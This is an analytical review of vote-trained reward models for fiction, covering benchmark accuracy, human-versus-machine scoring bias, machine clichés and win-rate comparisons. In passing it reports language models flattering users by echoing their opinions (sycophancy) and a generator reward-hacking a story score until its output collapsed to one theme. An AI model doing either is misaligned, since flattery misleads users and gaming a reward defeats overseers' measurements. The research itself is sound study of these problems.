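In Synthetic-Mirror the human text always wins, so a model can get a perfect score by recognizing machine writing, without judging quality. Pangram, a commercial detector of machine text, does so. The poor result on Art-or-Artifice is harder to blame on the test, because experts compared complete stories and OpenAI's o3 agreed with them in 85% of pairs. But the test has too few plots to distinguish a useless score from a moderately good one.

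LM Arena is the set most like the study with readers, since language models wrote all the texts and ordinary people judged them. Accuracy is similar too, at 56.4% in the study and 53.75% on LM Arena. Noise in the votes explains only part of the low accuracy, because Gemma 3 12B got 59.6% on the same comparisons, and 65.2% after Li and colleagues trained it.

In their results, Qwen3-4B without further training trails Fein and colleagues' Llama model by 15 points on LitBench, but scores 55.5% on LM Arena, about two points higher. So training on the Reddit votes gave the Llama model no visible advantage over a small general model on LM Arena. The Llama model's accuracy before that training would show whether the votes helped at all on these pairs, but Fein and colleagues don't report it.

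### Does accuracy follow the share of human text?

The model does best on the only set written entirely by people. One simple explanation is that it works on human writing and does worse as machine writing replaces it.

Among the other sets, accuracy doesn't rise steadily with the share of human writing. People wrote half the texts in Synthetic-Mirror, a quarter of those in Art-or-Artifice and none in LM Arena, yet LM Arena has the highest accuracy of the three. LAMP-Test is hard to compare with these because people edited a third of its texts but wrote none from scratch. Accuracy is high only in the one set written entirely by people, which has 150 pairs, and is near chance in the rest.

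Fein and colleagues give only an overall score for each set that mixes human and machine writing, so the LitBench model might be doing well on pairs of machine texts and badly on mixed pairs, or the reverse. In Art-or-Artifice, each plot has one human and three machine stories, which make six pairs, and three of these contain the human story. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu state that only 25% of the pairs compare human and machine writing, but the correct share is half, and 25% is the share of stories written by humans. They make the same mistake with LAMP-Test, where two pairs in three, not one in three, contain the version that a person edited. Xia and colleagues separate the two kinds of comparison in their benchmark, StoryRMB, but they didn't test the LitBench model on it.

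### The reply about edited drafts

Fein and colleagues introduce these results by saying that the benchmarks concern edited drafts, mostly of machine text, whereas LitBench concerns preferences between whole stories by human writers. They give this as a reason not to put much weight on the results.

This is a good answer for LAMP-Test, where the texts in each group share most of their sentences and a typical passage in the underlying collection has eight expert edits. Training on whole stories with different plots and narrators does little to teach a model what changes when an editor cuts a worn metaphor. The model that scored 76.1% in the table, by Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, had trained on exactly this kind of editing.

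None of the other sets contains edited drafts. Style-Mimic and Synthetic-Mirror both use single paragraphs, but the model did well on Style-Mimic, so short texts alone can't explain its failure on the others. Art-or-Artifice stories run from 1,500 to 2,500 words, while LitBench's length limit is roughly 1,500 words. Most of the stories are therefore longer than anything the model saw in training, which is a better explanation than editing. LM Arena differs in its requests and voters. A visitor who asks for something specific may vote for the response that follows the instructions more closely, which matters less to someone browsing Reddit.

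The reply is also right that most of the texts come from language models. But the main text of the same paper recommends the reward model for such texts. If machine writing is so different that poor results on it are weak evidence, the modest success in the study with readers can't show that the model works on machine writing despite the difference.

### Machine writing or expert taste?

Low accuracy could have two different causes. The model might misjudge machine stories by giving high scores to features that readers don't care about. Or it might judge them well by the standards of Reddit voters, and professional writers might have different standards. The second would matter much less to a developer who wants to please a wide audience.

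The results that involve only human or only machine texts, counting edited drafts as machine texts, can be arranged to compare these causes:

| Standard of judgment | Human texts | Machine texts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary readers | 78% (LitBench) | 56.4% (study), 53.75% (LM Arena) |
| Experts or literary reputation | 66.78% (Style-Mimic) | 47.77% (LAMP-Test) |

The figures are 22 to 24 points lower for machine texts than for human texts in the first row, and 19 points lower in the second. They are also lower for experts than for ordinary readers, by 11 points on human texts and 6 to 9 on machine texts. By this rough comparison, changing the writer makes more difference than changing the judge.

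The table has weaknesses. The 78% was measured on data from the same forum, selected by the same rules, as the training data, so it would be the highest figure anyway. Literary reputation isn't the same as an expert's opinion, and LAMP-Test is difficult for the reasons given above. Expert taste still doesn't easily explain the first row, because no experts were involved.

Experts and ordinary readers sometimes disagree consistently about machine writing. In the comparisons by Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, readers with graduate training strongly preferred human excerpts to those that models had written from a prompt (odds ratio 0.13, where values below 1 favour the human text), while general readers leaned toward the machine excerpts (1.82). If experts supplied the labels, a reward model that had learned popular taste perfectly would therefore get fewer than half the pairs right on some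 questions. GPT-4o gets 37.8% right on LAMP-Test, so it tends to pick the version that professionals liked less.

The LitBench model shows hardly any such pattern. It agrees with ordinary readers slightly more than 50% of the time and with professionals slightly less, and the shortfall with professionals could be chance. If its scores for machine stories still strongly reflected popular taste, both figures should be further from 50%. A weak trace of that taste and a lot of error would fit the numbers better.

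Work by Marco and colleagues suggests one reason why so little would remain. They used 17 measurable features, such as sentence length and variety of vocabulary, to predict how 101 readers ranked texts in five datasets. The readers fell into two groups. One, mostly lay readers, gave most weight to readability and rich language, while the other, mostly experts, gave more weight to the development of themes, rhetorical variety and changes of feeling. If Reddit voters resemble the first group, much of what a model learns from their votes may concern readability, which varies less among fluent machine stories. This last step is an inference, because Marco and colleagues didn't study Reddit votes.

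Reward models trained in other ways also do poorly when the obvious signs of quality are missing. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) presents 1,800 pairs of creative texts in English and Chinese that are free of grammatical and factual errors and matched in length. Reward models that give each text a score averaged 52.7% accuracy on these pairs. Generative reward models that reason in writing before they answer reached 81.8%, so the pairs did contain differences that a model could learn. On LitBench, however, written reasoning lowered accuracy, so it is risky to treat either result as a general rule about stories.

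Machine drafts can be ranked with some success. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu trained a model on expert edits to score texts from 1 to 10. They checked it with nine professional writers, who ranked drafts and edited versions of fiction, non-fiction and marketing copy. An individual writer preferred the higher-scoring text 55% of the time when two scores differed by half a point or less, and 80% of the time when they differed by more than three points. Professionals agree with one another more than crowd workers do, which makes their choices easier to predict. Even so, Fein and colleagues compared only the highest and lowest scores for each prompt, and their 56.4% is close to the 55% that the other model achieved when scores were nearly equal.

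## How the scores treat human stories against machine stories

A reward model can rank machine stories well among themselves and still score all of them too high, or too low, against human ones. Suppose every machine story's score contains an extra amount $b$ that has nothing to do with quality. Between two machine stories, $b$ cancels out. Between a machine story with true score $r_M$ and a human story with score $r_H$, it doesn't:

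$$P(\text{machine beats human}) = \sigma(r_M + b - r_H).$$

If the two stories are equally good, a $b$ of 1 gives the machine story a 73% chance of winning, and a $b$ of −1 gives it 27%. Votes on human stories can't determine $b$ or the weight of any other feature that human stories lack.

The extra amount matters to anyone who ranks human and machine stories together, for instance to filter training texts, or who wants to know whether a generator writes as well as people do.

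### An early vote-trained model

The oldest evidence dates from when machine stories were often incoherent. In *StoryER*, Chen, Vo and colleagues (2022) paired r/WritingPrompts stories that had at least 50 upvotes with stories for the same prompt that had an upvote count of zero or less. They collected 116,971 pairs and used 66,336 for training. Their model gives each story a score between 0 and 1, and the loss pushes the popular story's score at least 0.3 above the unpopular one's. On held-out pairs, the model picked the popular story 73.9% of the time.

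Human stories seldom repeat their plots or contradict themselves, so the votes taught the model little about such faults. Chen and colleagues therefore trained a second version with an additional set of deliberately broken stories, which they made with methods from two earlier measures of coherence. Its ranking loss has two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \max(0,\; s_{\text{low}} - s_{\text{high}} + 0.3) + \max(0,\; s_{\text{broken}} - s_{\text{low}} + 0.3).$$

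The second term disappears only when the broken story scores at least 0.3 below a story that forum readers hadn't liked.

To test the reward model on machine stories, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned one small generator on popular stories and another on unpopular ones, then asked people how much they enjoyed the output. The scores of the reward model trained only on votes had a rank correlation of 0.34 with these ratings, compared with 0.58 on human stories (1 would mean the same order, 0 no relation). Adding broken stories to the training data lowered these correlations to 0.27 and 0.53. On a separate set of machine stories that people had rated for coherence, adding them raised the correlation from 0.19 to 0.75.

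The enjoyment test used only machine stories that annotators had mistaken for human ones, so it left out the most garbled text. The correlation was still well below the one for human stories. Part of that difference may come from the human test set, where Chen and colleagues kept the stories that annotators agreed on most.

The average scores are more relevant to $b$:

| Texts | Trained on votes only | Trained on votes and broken stories |
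|---|---|---|
| Popular human stories | 0.692 | 0.884 |
| Unpopular human stories | 0.347 | 0.655 |
| Machine stories (averages for four generators) | 0.297 to 0.573 | 0.290 to 0.308 |
| BookCorpus, a collection of books | 0.285 | 0.416 |

In the votes-only version, three of the four generators scored above the unpopular human stories. After training on broken stories, all four scored far below them. The correlation between the model's scores and readers' enjoyment of machine stories fell only from 0.34 to 0.27. In this model, the level of the machine scores therefore depended heavily on what the developers had added to the votes, but the order of those scores depended on it much less.

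Chen and colleagues don't report how people's average ratings of the human and machine stories compared, so it's unclear which level was right. They suggest that books scored low because a different writing style throws off the model's scores. If so, a machine story might also get an odd score just because it doesn't read like a forum post.

These results no longer show how a vote-trained model would treat machine stories. Current language models seldom make the mistakes in the broken stories, so a penalty for those mistakes would rarely apply to their work. The improvement was already visible in 2024. *Do Language Models Enjoy Their Own Stories?*, by Chhun, Suchanek and Clavel, used two open language models to rate stories for WritingPrompts prompts from 1 to 5. Human stories averaged 3.42 from one model and 3.46 from the other. Stories by GPT-2, a model from 2019, averaged 2.63 and 2.64,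 while those by five newer models averaged between 3.83 and 4.08.

No people rated the newer models' stories, so those stories could have scored higher than the human ones because they were better written or because the judges were biased. One of the judges, Beluga-13B, gave its own stories the lowest average of the five newer models, so a bias toward their own stories doesn't fully explain the higher scores.

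### StoryRMB

Xia and colleagues built StoryRMB to test reward models on stories. Each of its 1,133 sets has a premise, one chosen story and three rejected ones, and a reward model is right only if it ranks the chosen story first. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Language models wrote all four stories in 624 sets. In the other 509, the chosen story is by a human, from WritingPrompts, and the three rejected ones are by language models.

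| Model | Type | Sets correct |
|---|---|---|
| QRM, 8 billion parameters | General reward model | 14.9% |
| InternLM2, 7 billion | General reward model | 18.7% |
| InternLM2, 20 billion | General reward model | 21.3% |
| WQRM | Reward model trained on expert edits | 24.0% |
| Skywork, 8 billion | General reward model | 31.0% |
| Skywork, 27 billion | General reward model | 32.7% |
| ArmoRM, 8 billion | General reward model | 49.7% |
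| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Off-the-shelf judge | 56.8% |
| Grok 3 | Off-the-shelf judge | 62.4% |
| GPT-4o | Off-the-shelf judge | 66.3% |

The standard error for guessing is 1.3 points, so the first three models do significantly worse than chance. Low scores for human stories could explain this. A model that never ranked a human story first, and guessed when all four were machine-written, would get a quarter of the 624 machine-only sets right, or 13.8% of the whole benchmark, which is close to QRM's 14.9%.

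The match could be a coincidence, but Xia and colleagues also compared the two kinds of set directly and found that existing models did significantly worse when the chosen story was human. They give exact figures for a method based on the one in Chhun and colleagues' study, in which a language model rates each story separately. It scored 94% on the machine-only sets and 54% on the sets with a human story. Its combined score of 76% is about ten points higher than GPT-4o's in the table, so the way a model is asked for a judgment also affects the score.

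Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu likewise found that off-the-shelf judges did particularly badly on pairs of human and machine text.

None of the models in the table is a reward model trained on votes. The closest one that Xia and colleagues tested is their own StoryReward, but only about 6% of its training pairs used readership counts. General reward models are trained mostly on judgments of chatbot answers, so their bias toward machine stories may not carry over to a model trained on forum votes. Fein and colleagues report that their LitBench model performed at chance on Synthetic-Mirror, which suggests that it doesn't consistently score human or machine writing higher, at least in single paragraphs.

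### Were the human stories really better?

Whether StoryRMB shows a bias depends on its labels. Xia and colleagues presumed that the human story was the best of the four, citing the quality control on WritingPrompts and their own removal of stories under 100 words. They asked annotators, who were English majors, only to confirm this. Annotators could mark a set as "unsure", which removed 91 of the original 600 sets, but a machine story could not win any set. The question also seems to have identified the human story, which may have influenced the annotators.

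In the machine-only sets, the labels began as scores from four language models (GLM-4.5, Qwen2.5-Max, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1). In 230 sets, the models' rankings agreed on fewer than roughly 80% of story pairs, so annotators ranked the stories themselves. In the other 394, annotators checked a ranking based on the models' average scores and kept it if they couldn't decide. Another language model that rates stories much as these four do therefore has an advantage on these labels. It has no such advantage when the chosen story is human, because no language model helped to choose it. This difference, rather than a dislike of human writing, may explain part of the gap between 94% and 54%.

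Length may also affect the scores. Xia and colleagues mention that reward models tend to favour longer answers, and they gave the generators a minimum word count but gave the human writers none. They don't report the lengths of human and machine stories separately. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro had also written some of the stories they later judged.

As on Synthetic-Mirror, a model could do well on this benchmark just by recognizing human writing. If it did so perfectly and guessed on the machine-only sets, it would get 58.7% right. In practice this seems hard to learn. Xia and colleagues first trained a reward model directly on human stories as winners and machine stories as losers, and it averaged below 30% on the benchmark. They suspect that it relied on superficial differences in language.

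### Readers and a judge on the same stories

Ratings from readers who don't know who wrote each story are a better standard. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) reports such ratings for 100 human stories from WritingPrompts and 100 machine stories of 200 to 500 words. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Large 3 each wrote 20 of the machine stories. Readers and an off-the-shelf judge, Llama-3.3-70B, rated the stories from 1 to 5 on 11 dimensions. The table shows the ratings on four dimensions and the average of all 11.

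| Dimension | Readers, human stories | Readers, machine stories | Judge, human stories | Judge, machine stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Average of all 11 | 3.15 | 3.30 | 4.49 | 4.89 |

Readers rated human and machine stories nearly alike. The only statistically significant differences were in authenticity and elaboration, and both favoured the machine stories. The judge rated machine stories significantly higher on every dimension, by an average of 0.40 points, almost three times the readers' average gap of 0.14.

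The two gaps are about equal for overall creativity, but the judge could not have scored the machine stories any higher. It gave all 100 of them a 5 for creativity and for five other dimensions. Its scores on these six dimensions can't help anyone choose among machine stories, but they still rank machine stories above human ones.

Tutone and colleagues call this a self-preference bias, but Llama wrote none of the stories, so it must prefer something that stories from different language models have in common. That may be predictability, since the judge's ratings tended to fall on all 11 dimensions as a story's perplexity rose, and machine stories usually have lower perplexity than human ones. Readers' ratings also fell slightly as perplexity rose on almost every dimension, so some preference for predictable text would match their taste.

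The study used only one judge, which is now old. It also collected only 441 ratings from 115 people, or about 2.2 per story. Participants could read the stories in English or Italian, and 91% were native Italian speakers. Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories into Italian, so anyone who read those versions was reading a language model's prose. The translation could have hidden differences in style that readers of the originals would have noticed.

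Even so, the ratings are hard to reconcile with StoryRMB's labels. Both studies took their human stories from WritingPrompts, but Xia and colleagues' annotators confirmed the human story as the best of four in 85% of sets. If human and machine stories were equally good on average, the human story would come first in about 25% of sets of four. A method that ranked it first 54% of the time would then be biased toward human stories, not against them. The studies differ in their generators, readers and story lengths, so both could be right about their own stories. A drop in accuracy on sets with a human story is evidence of bias only to the extent that the labels are right.

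The question is still open for vote-trained models. They usually start from language models, so they might inherit a bias toward predictable text, which training on votes might weaken or strengthen. Tutone and colleagues have released their stories and ratings, so scoring those stories with the LitBench model would be an easy first test. However, their human and machine stories answer different prompts, and the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't make scores comparable across prompts. In a better test, current language models would write new stories for the human stories' prompts, and readers would compare each pair without knowing who wrote which.

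## Whether and why the score overlooks machine clichés

If vote-trained reward models give predictable text higher scores, they probably also fail to penalise machine clichés, which are the phrases, names, openings and plot turns that language models produce far more often than human writers do. Researchers find these clichés by counting across thousands of texts, while a reward model scores one story or one pair at a time.

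### Counting against a human baseline

The commonest words in machine stories are mostly just the commonest words in English, so a plain count doesn't pick out clichés. Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, compare a phrase's frequency in machine text with its frequency in human text:

$$\rho(p) = \frac{f_{\text{machine}}(p)}{f_{\text{human}}(p)}.$$

They start by having a model write 2,000 pieces from Reddit writing prompts. They count single words, then delete very common words and count runs of two or three, so "her heart hammered against her ribs" would count as "heart hammered ribs". The human frequencies come from a general word-frequency database for single words, and from Reddit fiction and Project Gutenberg books for phrases. They divide the model's frequency for each word or phrase by the human frequency and sort the results to list the model's most overused expressions.

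Suppose the 2,000 pieces contain a million words, including 6,000 uses of "said" and 300 of "shimmered". A human collection of 50 million words has 300,000 uses of "said" and 50 of "shimmered". "Said" then occurs 6,000 times per million words in both, so its ratio is 1. "Shimmered" occurs 300 times per million words in the machine text and once per million in the human text, so its ratio is 300.

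In Gemma 3 12B's writing, "shimmered" was 2,882 times as common as in human writing, "heart hammered ribs" 1,192 times, "voice trembling slightly" 731 times and the name Elara 85,513 times. The ratios for sentence patterns are much lower. In some models, "It's not X, it's Y" was 6.3 times as common as in human writing.

The largest ratios are imprecise because they divide by very small numbers. Hamilton and Mimno found only six uses of "Elara" in 272,600 human stories from WritingPrompts, so six more would halve any ratio based on that collection. A high ratio also doesn't mean that most stories contain the phrase. If people write "heart hammered ribs" once in ten million words, a ratio of 1,192 means about 119 uses per million words, or about one use per 17 stories of 500 words.

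Other researchers compare a model's texts with one another. *SlopBench* (Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh, 2026) had 18 models do 112 everyday writing tasks up to ten times each, which produced 19,928 emails, essays, chat messages and social posts, but no fiction. For each task, it measured the share of answers that began with the same five words, subtracted the share a model would get without repeating itself, and rescaled the result to a score from 0 to 100. If six answers out of ten begin alike, the score is $100 \times (0.6 - 0.1)/(1 - 0.1)$, or about 56. Average scores ranged from 25 for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 91 for Mistral Large. Many of the repeated email openings were greetings, but ignoring greetings and headings lowered no model's score by more than nine points.

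Roongta and colleagues also compared how often 17 fixed constructions appear in machine text and in human writing from before ChatGPT. The typical model used "delve" and "tapestry", two words notorious in earlier machine text, no more often than people did, so a list of clichés can go out of date as models change. But even the lowest rate of dashes for any model was 12 times the highest human rate.

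The best evidence on names comes from Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*. They collected 44,782 stories in four languages from 20 models. Most of the stories had to be built around five pictures. Without instructions about names, a model used its most common name for an average of 21% of its named characters. Two characters drawn at random from a model's stories shared a name 7.3% of the time.

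Openings were less concentrated. Measured by the first four words, the most common story opening accounted for 2.7% to 4.4% of openings at the median model and 22% at most. Exact matching misses reworded versions of the same opening, so the real repetition is probably greater. The first author also reviewed 80 common sentence openers from the English and Spanish stories, and judged 60 to be clichés, 16 uncertain and 4 legitimate. The study's reported 94% confirmation rate excludes the uncertain ones.

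### What the votes could have taught

Training on votes changes the weight of a feature only if the two stories in a pair differ in that feature, and some machine clichés hardly appear in forum stories. The table compares Hamilton and Mimno's 20,000 machine stories with the human stories from WritingPrompts. The last column applies the human rate to LitBench's 50,309 training stories, assuming they use these words as often as the WritingPrompts stories do.

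| Word | Machine stories containing it | Human stories containing it | Expected number of LitBench training stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| lighthouse | 51.2% | 0.09% | 43 |
| keeper | 48.1% | 0.28% | 142 |
| Elias | 26.5% | 0.02% | 9 |
| Mara | 16.7% | 0.04% | 20 |
| Elara | 13.1% | 0.001% | 0 or 1 |

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap. The machine stories were written in response to bare requests such as "Write a story", while forum writers had a premise to follow, and few premises call for a lighthouse. But a premise seldom specifies a character's name, and the names are the rarest words in the table. Only nine stories have an Elias in them, too few for the votes to show whether readers like the name.

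Rarity is a weaker explanation for sentence patterns. If machine text has six times as many sentences of the form "It's not X, it's Y", forum stories must still contain plenty of them, so the votes contain some evidence of how readers responded.

That evidence may be out of date because Fein and colleagues took their training stories from before 2023, when few readers had seen much machine fiction. To a voter in 2018, a "voice barely above a whisper" was an ordinary stock phrase, not one they had read repeatedly in chatbot stories. A reward model that learned that voter's opinion perfectly could still predict a 2026 reader's opinion incorrectly.

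This explanation assumes that readers have become less tolerant of such phrases, which nobody seems to have measured. Researchers could use the forum to check this by comparing how stories with a given phrase fared against their rivals before and after 2023, though they would have to exclude machine-written posts as far as possible.

Some clichés also resemble things that voters liked, such as inner reflection and twists. "She felt a profound sense of loss" is worn wording, but it describes an inner state. A reward model that has learned to favor inner reflection may score the sentence well for its subject without penalizing the phrase. Likewise, it may reward a twist that a generator uses in every story, because each story still contains a twist.

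The instructions for a generative reward model can make it more likely to overlook machine clichés. Ling and colleagues give theirs a list of popular qualities that includes emotional resonance and originality. Emotional language can be found in a single story, but originality depends on what else has been written, and the model is given only one other story for comparison.

The resemblance doesn't help every stock ending, since forum voters disliked sudden turns from despair to hope.

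### One hundred stories with the same ending

More recent votes on machine stories could reduce all of these problems, but they would not remove a more basic one. Repetition is a property of a collection, and a Bradley-Terry model scores each story using only its text and, at most, its prompt, so the score of one story in a collection of 100 cannot depend on the other 99.

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) note in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* that "Okay" is a harmless way to begin one chatbot reply but not most of them. Names can be overused in the same way. In the French stories collected by Mozo Quesada and colleagues, 16.6% of characters were named Leo. Leo was also the most common name among children born in France in 2020, but only 0.7% of them were given it. No reader would object to one boy named Leo, so a reward model would be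 wrong to lower a story's score for including him.

This can mislead a developer. Suppose a developer has two drafts for each of 100 prompts. In one draft of each pair, the narrator turns out to have been dead all along, and the reward model correctly scores that draft 0.5 higher, in the sense that someone who read only that pair would value the ending that much more. The developer keeps the higher-scoring draft every time and ends up with 100 dead narrators. By total score, this collection is 50 points better than the 100 rejected drafts.

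Suppose one person reads all 100 stories. To this reader, the ending is worth 0.5 points in the first story, 0.4 in the second, and 0.1 less in each story after that until the eleventh, where it reaches −0.5 and stays there. The first ten endings add up to 0.5 and the other 90 to −45. For this reader, the collection is 44.5 points worse than the rejected drafts, even though the reward model ranked every individual pair correctly.

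The best collection for this reader would use the ending five or six times, for a gain of 1.5 points. No fixed weight on the ending can produce that collection. The developer keeps all 100 stories with dead narrators if the weight is positive and none if it is negative, even though the reader would have liked the first few.

The numbers are invented, and the example assumes that the rejected drafts have varied endings. The example also applies only to people who read many of the stories, such as a regular chatbot user or a magazine editor with a pile of submissions. Someone who asks a chatbot for one bedtime story loses nothing if a thousand other families get the same one. Xu and colleagues write that reading several machine texts for the same prompt can be "a deflating experience".

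A generative reward model reads two stories together, but this helps very little in catching machine clichés. It has to pick one winner, so a fault that both stories share can't count against both. It also has no access to the stories that the generator wrote for other prompts.

Banning a list of expressions is also only a partial solution. When Mozo Quesada and colleagues told each model to avoid its 20 most common names, the chance that two characters shared a name fell from about 7% to under 2% on average. But most of the remaining repetition came from names that became common only under the ban, which no list drawn up beforehand would have contained. Gemma 3 27B, for example, named 44 characters Hemlock in about 200 stories.

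Human judges who see only one pair at a time may miss the repetition too. Mozo Quesada and colleagues had three readers compare stories without knowing how the names had been chosen. Twelve of the pairs compared a story that used the model's usual names with one whose names were selected to avoid repetition. A majority found the less repetitive names more natural in six pairs and the usual names more natural in two, and the other four were ties. The readers also judged which story was more creative, and the one with the usual names won seven of the ten pairs that produced a majority. Either result could easily be chance.

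This was a tiny test, and one of the readers was the study's first author. Still, it suggests that new votes on pairs of machine stories might not train a reward model to penalize repeated names unless the voters also knew what the generator's other stories were like.

### How far people agree about slop

Counts show which expressions are overused, but not how much readers mind them. The obvious check is to ask people which texts are "slop", the popular term for low-quality machine writing. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2025), three professional copy-editors read the same 45 news articles and 10 answers to search queries and judged whether each was slop.

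The three pairs of editors barely agreed on which texts were slop, with $\kappa$ values of −0.12, 0.01 and 0.11, all close to chance. Roongta and colleagues cite a range from −0.15 to 0.29, which is for the news articles alone. Shaib and colleagues caution that $\kappa$ can look too low when one answer is much rarer than the other, and the editors called only about a third of the texts slop. A measure less sensitive to this imbalance gave values between 0.07 and 0.21, which is still poor.

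The editors agreed more about where the problems were. In the articles, 64% to 80% of what one editor highlighted overlapped with another's highlights, depending on the pair. They seem to have noticed many of the same weak passages but disagreed about how many it takes to spoil a text.

The editors hardly agreed with one another, which also makes automatic judges hard to assess. Given the editors' guidelines, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini labelled between 3% and 8% of the texts as slop and agreed with the editors no better than chance. Shaib and colleagues also tried the reward model that Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu had trained on expert edits. Its scores correlated only weakly with the slop labels, at 0.25 for news and 0.15 for the search answers. For news, they correlated more strongly with the number of highlighted passages, at 0.48, so this reward model did respond to some of the faults.

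Roongta and colleagues also sought support for their mechanical scores from a larger group, asking visitors to their website to pick the sloppier of two answers to the same task. The correlation between the resulting ratings and the mechanical scores was −0.12 (95% interval −0.55 to 0.37). Agreement would produce a negative correlation, because higher ratings meant cleaner writing and higher scores meant sloppier writing. But the ratings were so noisy that they would have spread out almost as much if all 18 models had been equally sloppy. The result therefore neither confirms nor refutes the mechanical scores.

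None of this evidence is about fiction, and "slop" covers much more than clichés such as a lighthouse keeper named Elias. Shaib and colleagues' definition includes factual errors and irrelevant material. Readers may agree more when asked a narrower question. In the name study, the three readers agreed well about which of two stories had the more natural names, with agreement of 0.80 on a scale similar to $\kappa$.

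### The missing test

No published study seems to have added machine clichés to stories, or removed them, and then rescored the stories with a vote-trained reward model. The claim that these models overlook individual clichés is therefore inferred from what they learned. When Baldo and colleagues trained a generator on the LitBench model's scores alone, its stories collapsed to a single theme, so the score evidently did not prevent repetition. This result gives the claim some indirect support, but it doesn't show how the model scores any particular phrase.

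A direct test could begin with names, because they can be swapped without rewriting the story. Researchers would take machine stories with a character named Elara, replace the name throughout with one that is ordinary in human fiction, and compare the scores of the two versions. They should try several replacement names, and also swap one ordinary name for another to see how much the score changes when no cliché is involved.

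Phrases are harder, because rewriting them can easily improve or damage something else. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) describes a suitable procedure. A language model edits one feature of a text and is instructed to change nothing else, including awkward phrasing. Claude Sonnet checks the result, Claude Opus tries once to repair a failed edit, and edits that still fail are discarded.

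*RewardExplainer* (2026) uses similar edits to find out what a reward model responds to. GPT-5-mini judged the quality of the rewrites on a ten-point scale. Simply asking for a rewrite scored 9.4 for adding a feature and 8.0 for removing one, while a more guided method scored 9.6 and 9.3. Removing a cliché may therefore need more care than inserting one, especially if the editor is a language model and replaces one stock phrase with another.

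Readers would have to compare the same pairs, because a reward model that ignores a phrase is wrong only if readers care about it. The Bradley-Terry model converts readers' preferences into score gaps that can be compared with the reward model's. If 60% of readers prefer the version without the cliché, that version should score higher by $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. An average gap near zero would mean that the reward model overlooks the cliché, and a higher average score for the version with the cliché would mean that the model rewards it.

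Half the readers should judge the story pairs without any reading beforehand, and the other half after reading twenty machine-written stories. If only the second group objects to the clichés, the problem is their repetition across stories, and correcting how the reward model scores each phrase won't be enough.

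## Using the score to compare story generators

A developer with two versions of a story generator often wants to know only which version writes better on average. A reward model trained on votes can help even if it ranks many individual pairs wrongly, because some of its mistakes cancel out over a large number of stories.

Both generators write a story for each prompt on a long list, and the reward model picks the better story. A generator's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins, and 50% is a tie. A generative reward model judges each pair twice, once in each order. If it always chose the first story, each generator would win once per pair. Position bias therefore moves the win rates toward 50% without favoring either generator.

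Suppose that one generator's story really is better in a share $w$ of the pairs, and that the reward model picks the better story with probability $a$, whichever generator wrote it. The reported win rate is then

$$W = a\,w + (1-a)(1-w).$$

If $w$ is 70% and $a$ is 78%, the reward model's accuracy on LitBench's human stories, the win rate is 61%. If $a$ is only 54%, about the LitBench model's accuracy on LM Arena, the win rate is 51.6%. The better generator still wins more than half the pairs, but it takes about 4,000 pairs to distinguish 51.6% from 50%.

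The formula is valid only if the reward model's errors don't depend on which generator wrote the story. If the model overvalues something that only one generator does, the resulting errors all favour that generator, and scoring more stories only makes the wrong result look more certain.

### A win rate of 88%

Ling and colleagues mainly aimed to reduce sycophancy, the tendency of language models to repeat users' opinions back to them. They also used a judge trained on votes to test whether less sycophantic models write more creatively.

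They took 400 prompts in which a fictional person describes their views and asks a question about politics or language research. They told the model to act as a sycophant, collected its answers, and paired each answer with the original prompt, without that instruction. Then they trained the model to make these answers less likely. Their version of the loss is

$$\ell = -\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma(\beta \bar{L}),$$

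where $\bar{L}$ is a weighted average of $-\log p$ over the tokens of the sycophantic answer, $p$ is the probability that the model gives to each token, and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss is small when the model finds the answer improbable. The first 15 tokens get a tenth of the normal weight or less, because otherwise the model could satisfy the loss mainly by dropping openings such as "You are absolutely right!" A second term trains the model to keep giving its own non-sycophantic answers.

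None of the 400 prompts asked for a story. After training, the share of answers that matched the user's opinion fell from 90% to 49% for Llama-3-8B and from 91% to 77% for Qwen2.5-7B. Each trained model and its original version then wrote competing stories for LitBench prompts, with a limit of 1,500 words for Llama and 300 for Qwen. The trained Llama won 88.2% of its comparisons, and the trained Qwen won 70.45%.

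Ling and colleagues don't state the number of story pairs, but every win rate they report is a multiple of 0.05%, as it would be with 1,000 pairs judged in both orders. The standard error would then be at most about 1.6 points, so luck can't explain either win rate.

The judge was the LitBench-trained Qwen2.5-1.5B model. Ling and colleagues didn't report a test of its accuracy. They relied on Fein and colleagues' finding that generative reward models of this size agree with the votes more than 75% of the time. That figure is for human stories, while language models wrote both stories in every pair here.

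The formula for $W$ implies that a judge that is right 78% of the time, with mistakes that favour neither side, can't report a win rate above 78%, even if every one of the changed model's stories is better. For the win rate to reach 88.2%, the judge must either have been more accurate on these pairs than on human stories or have made mistakes that favoured the changed model. Higher accuracy is possible because the training may have changed the stories so much that the better one was obvious. Mistakes that favoured the changed model are also possible, and we can't tell from the win rate which explanation is right.

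Llama's stories came to share fewer phrases with one another, and the share of distinct two-word sequences rose from 28% to 35%. Qwen's stories changed much less on both measures. The judge sees only one pair of stories at a time, so greater variety across a collection can't directly raise the win rate, but less predictable wording within each story might.

Ling and colleagues also compared 30 checkpoints, which are copies of Llama saved during training, and found a correlation of −0.96 between sycophancy and the win rate. All the checkpoints come from training runs that change the model in much the same way, so anything else that changes steadily during training would show a similar correlation with the win rate. Ling and colleagues say they haven't established that reducing sycophancy causes the improvement.

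### A rubric score for comparison

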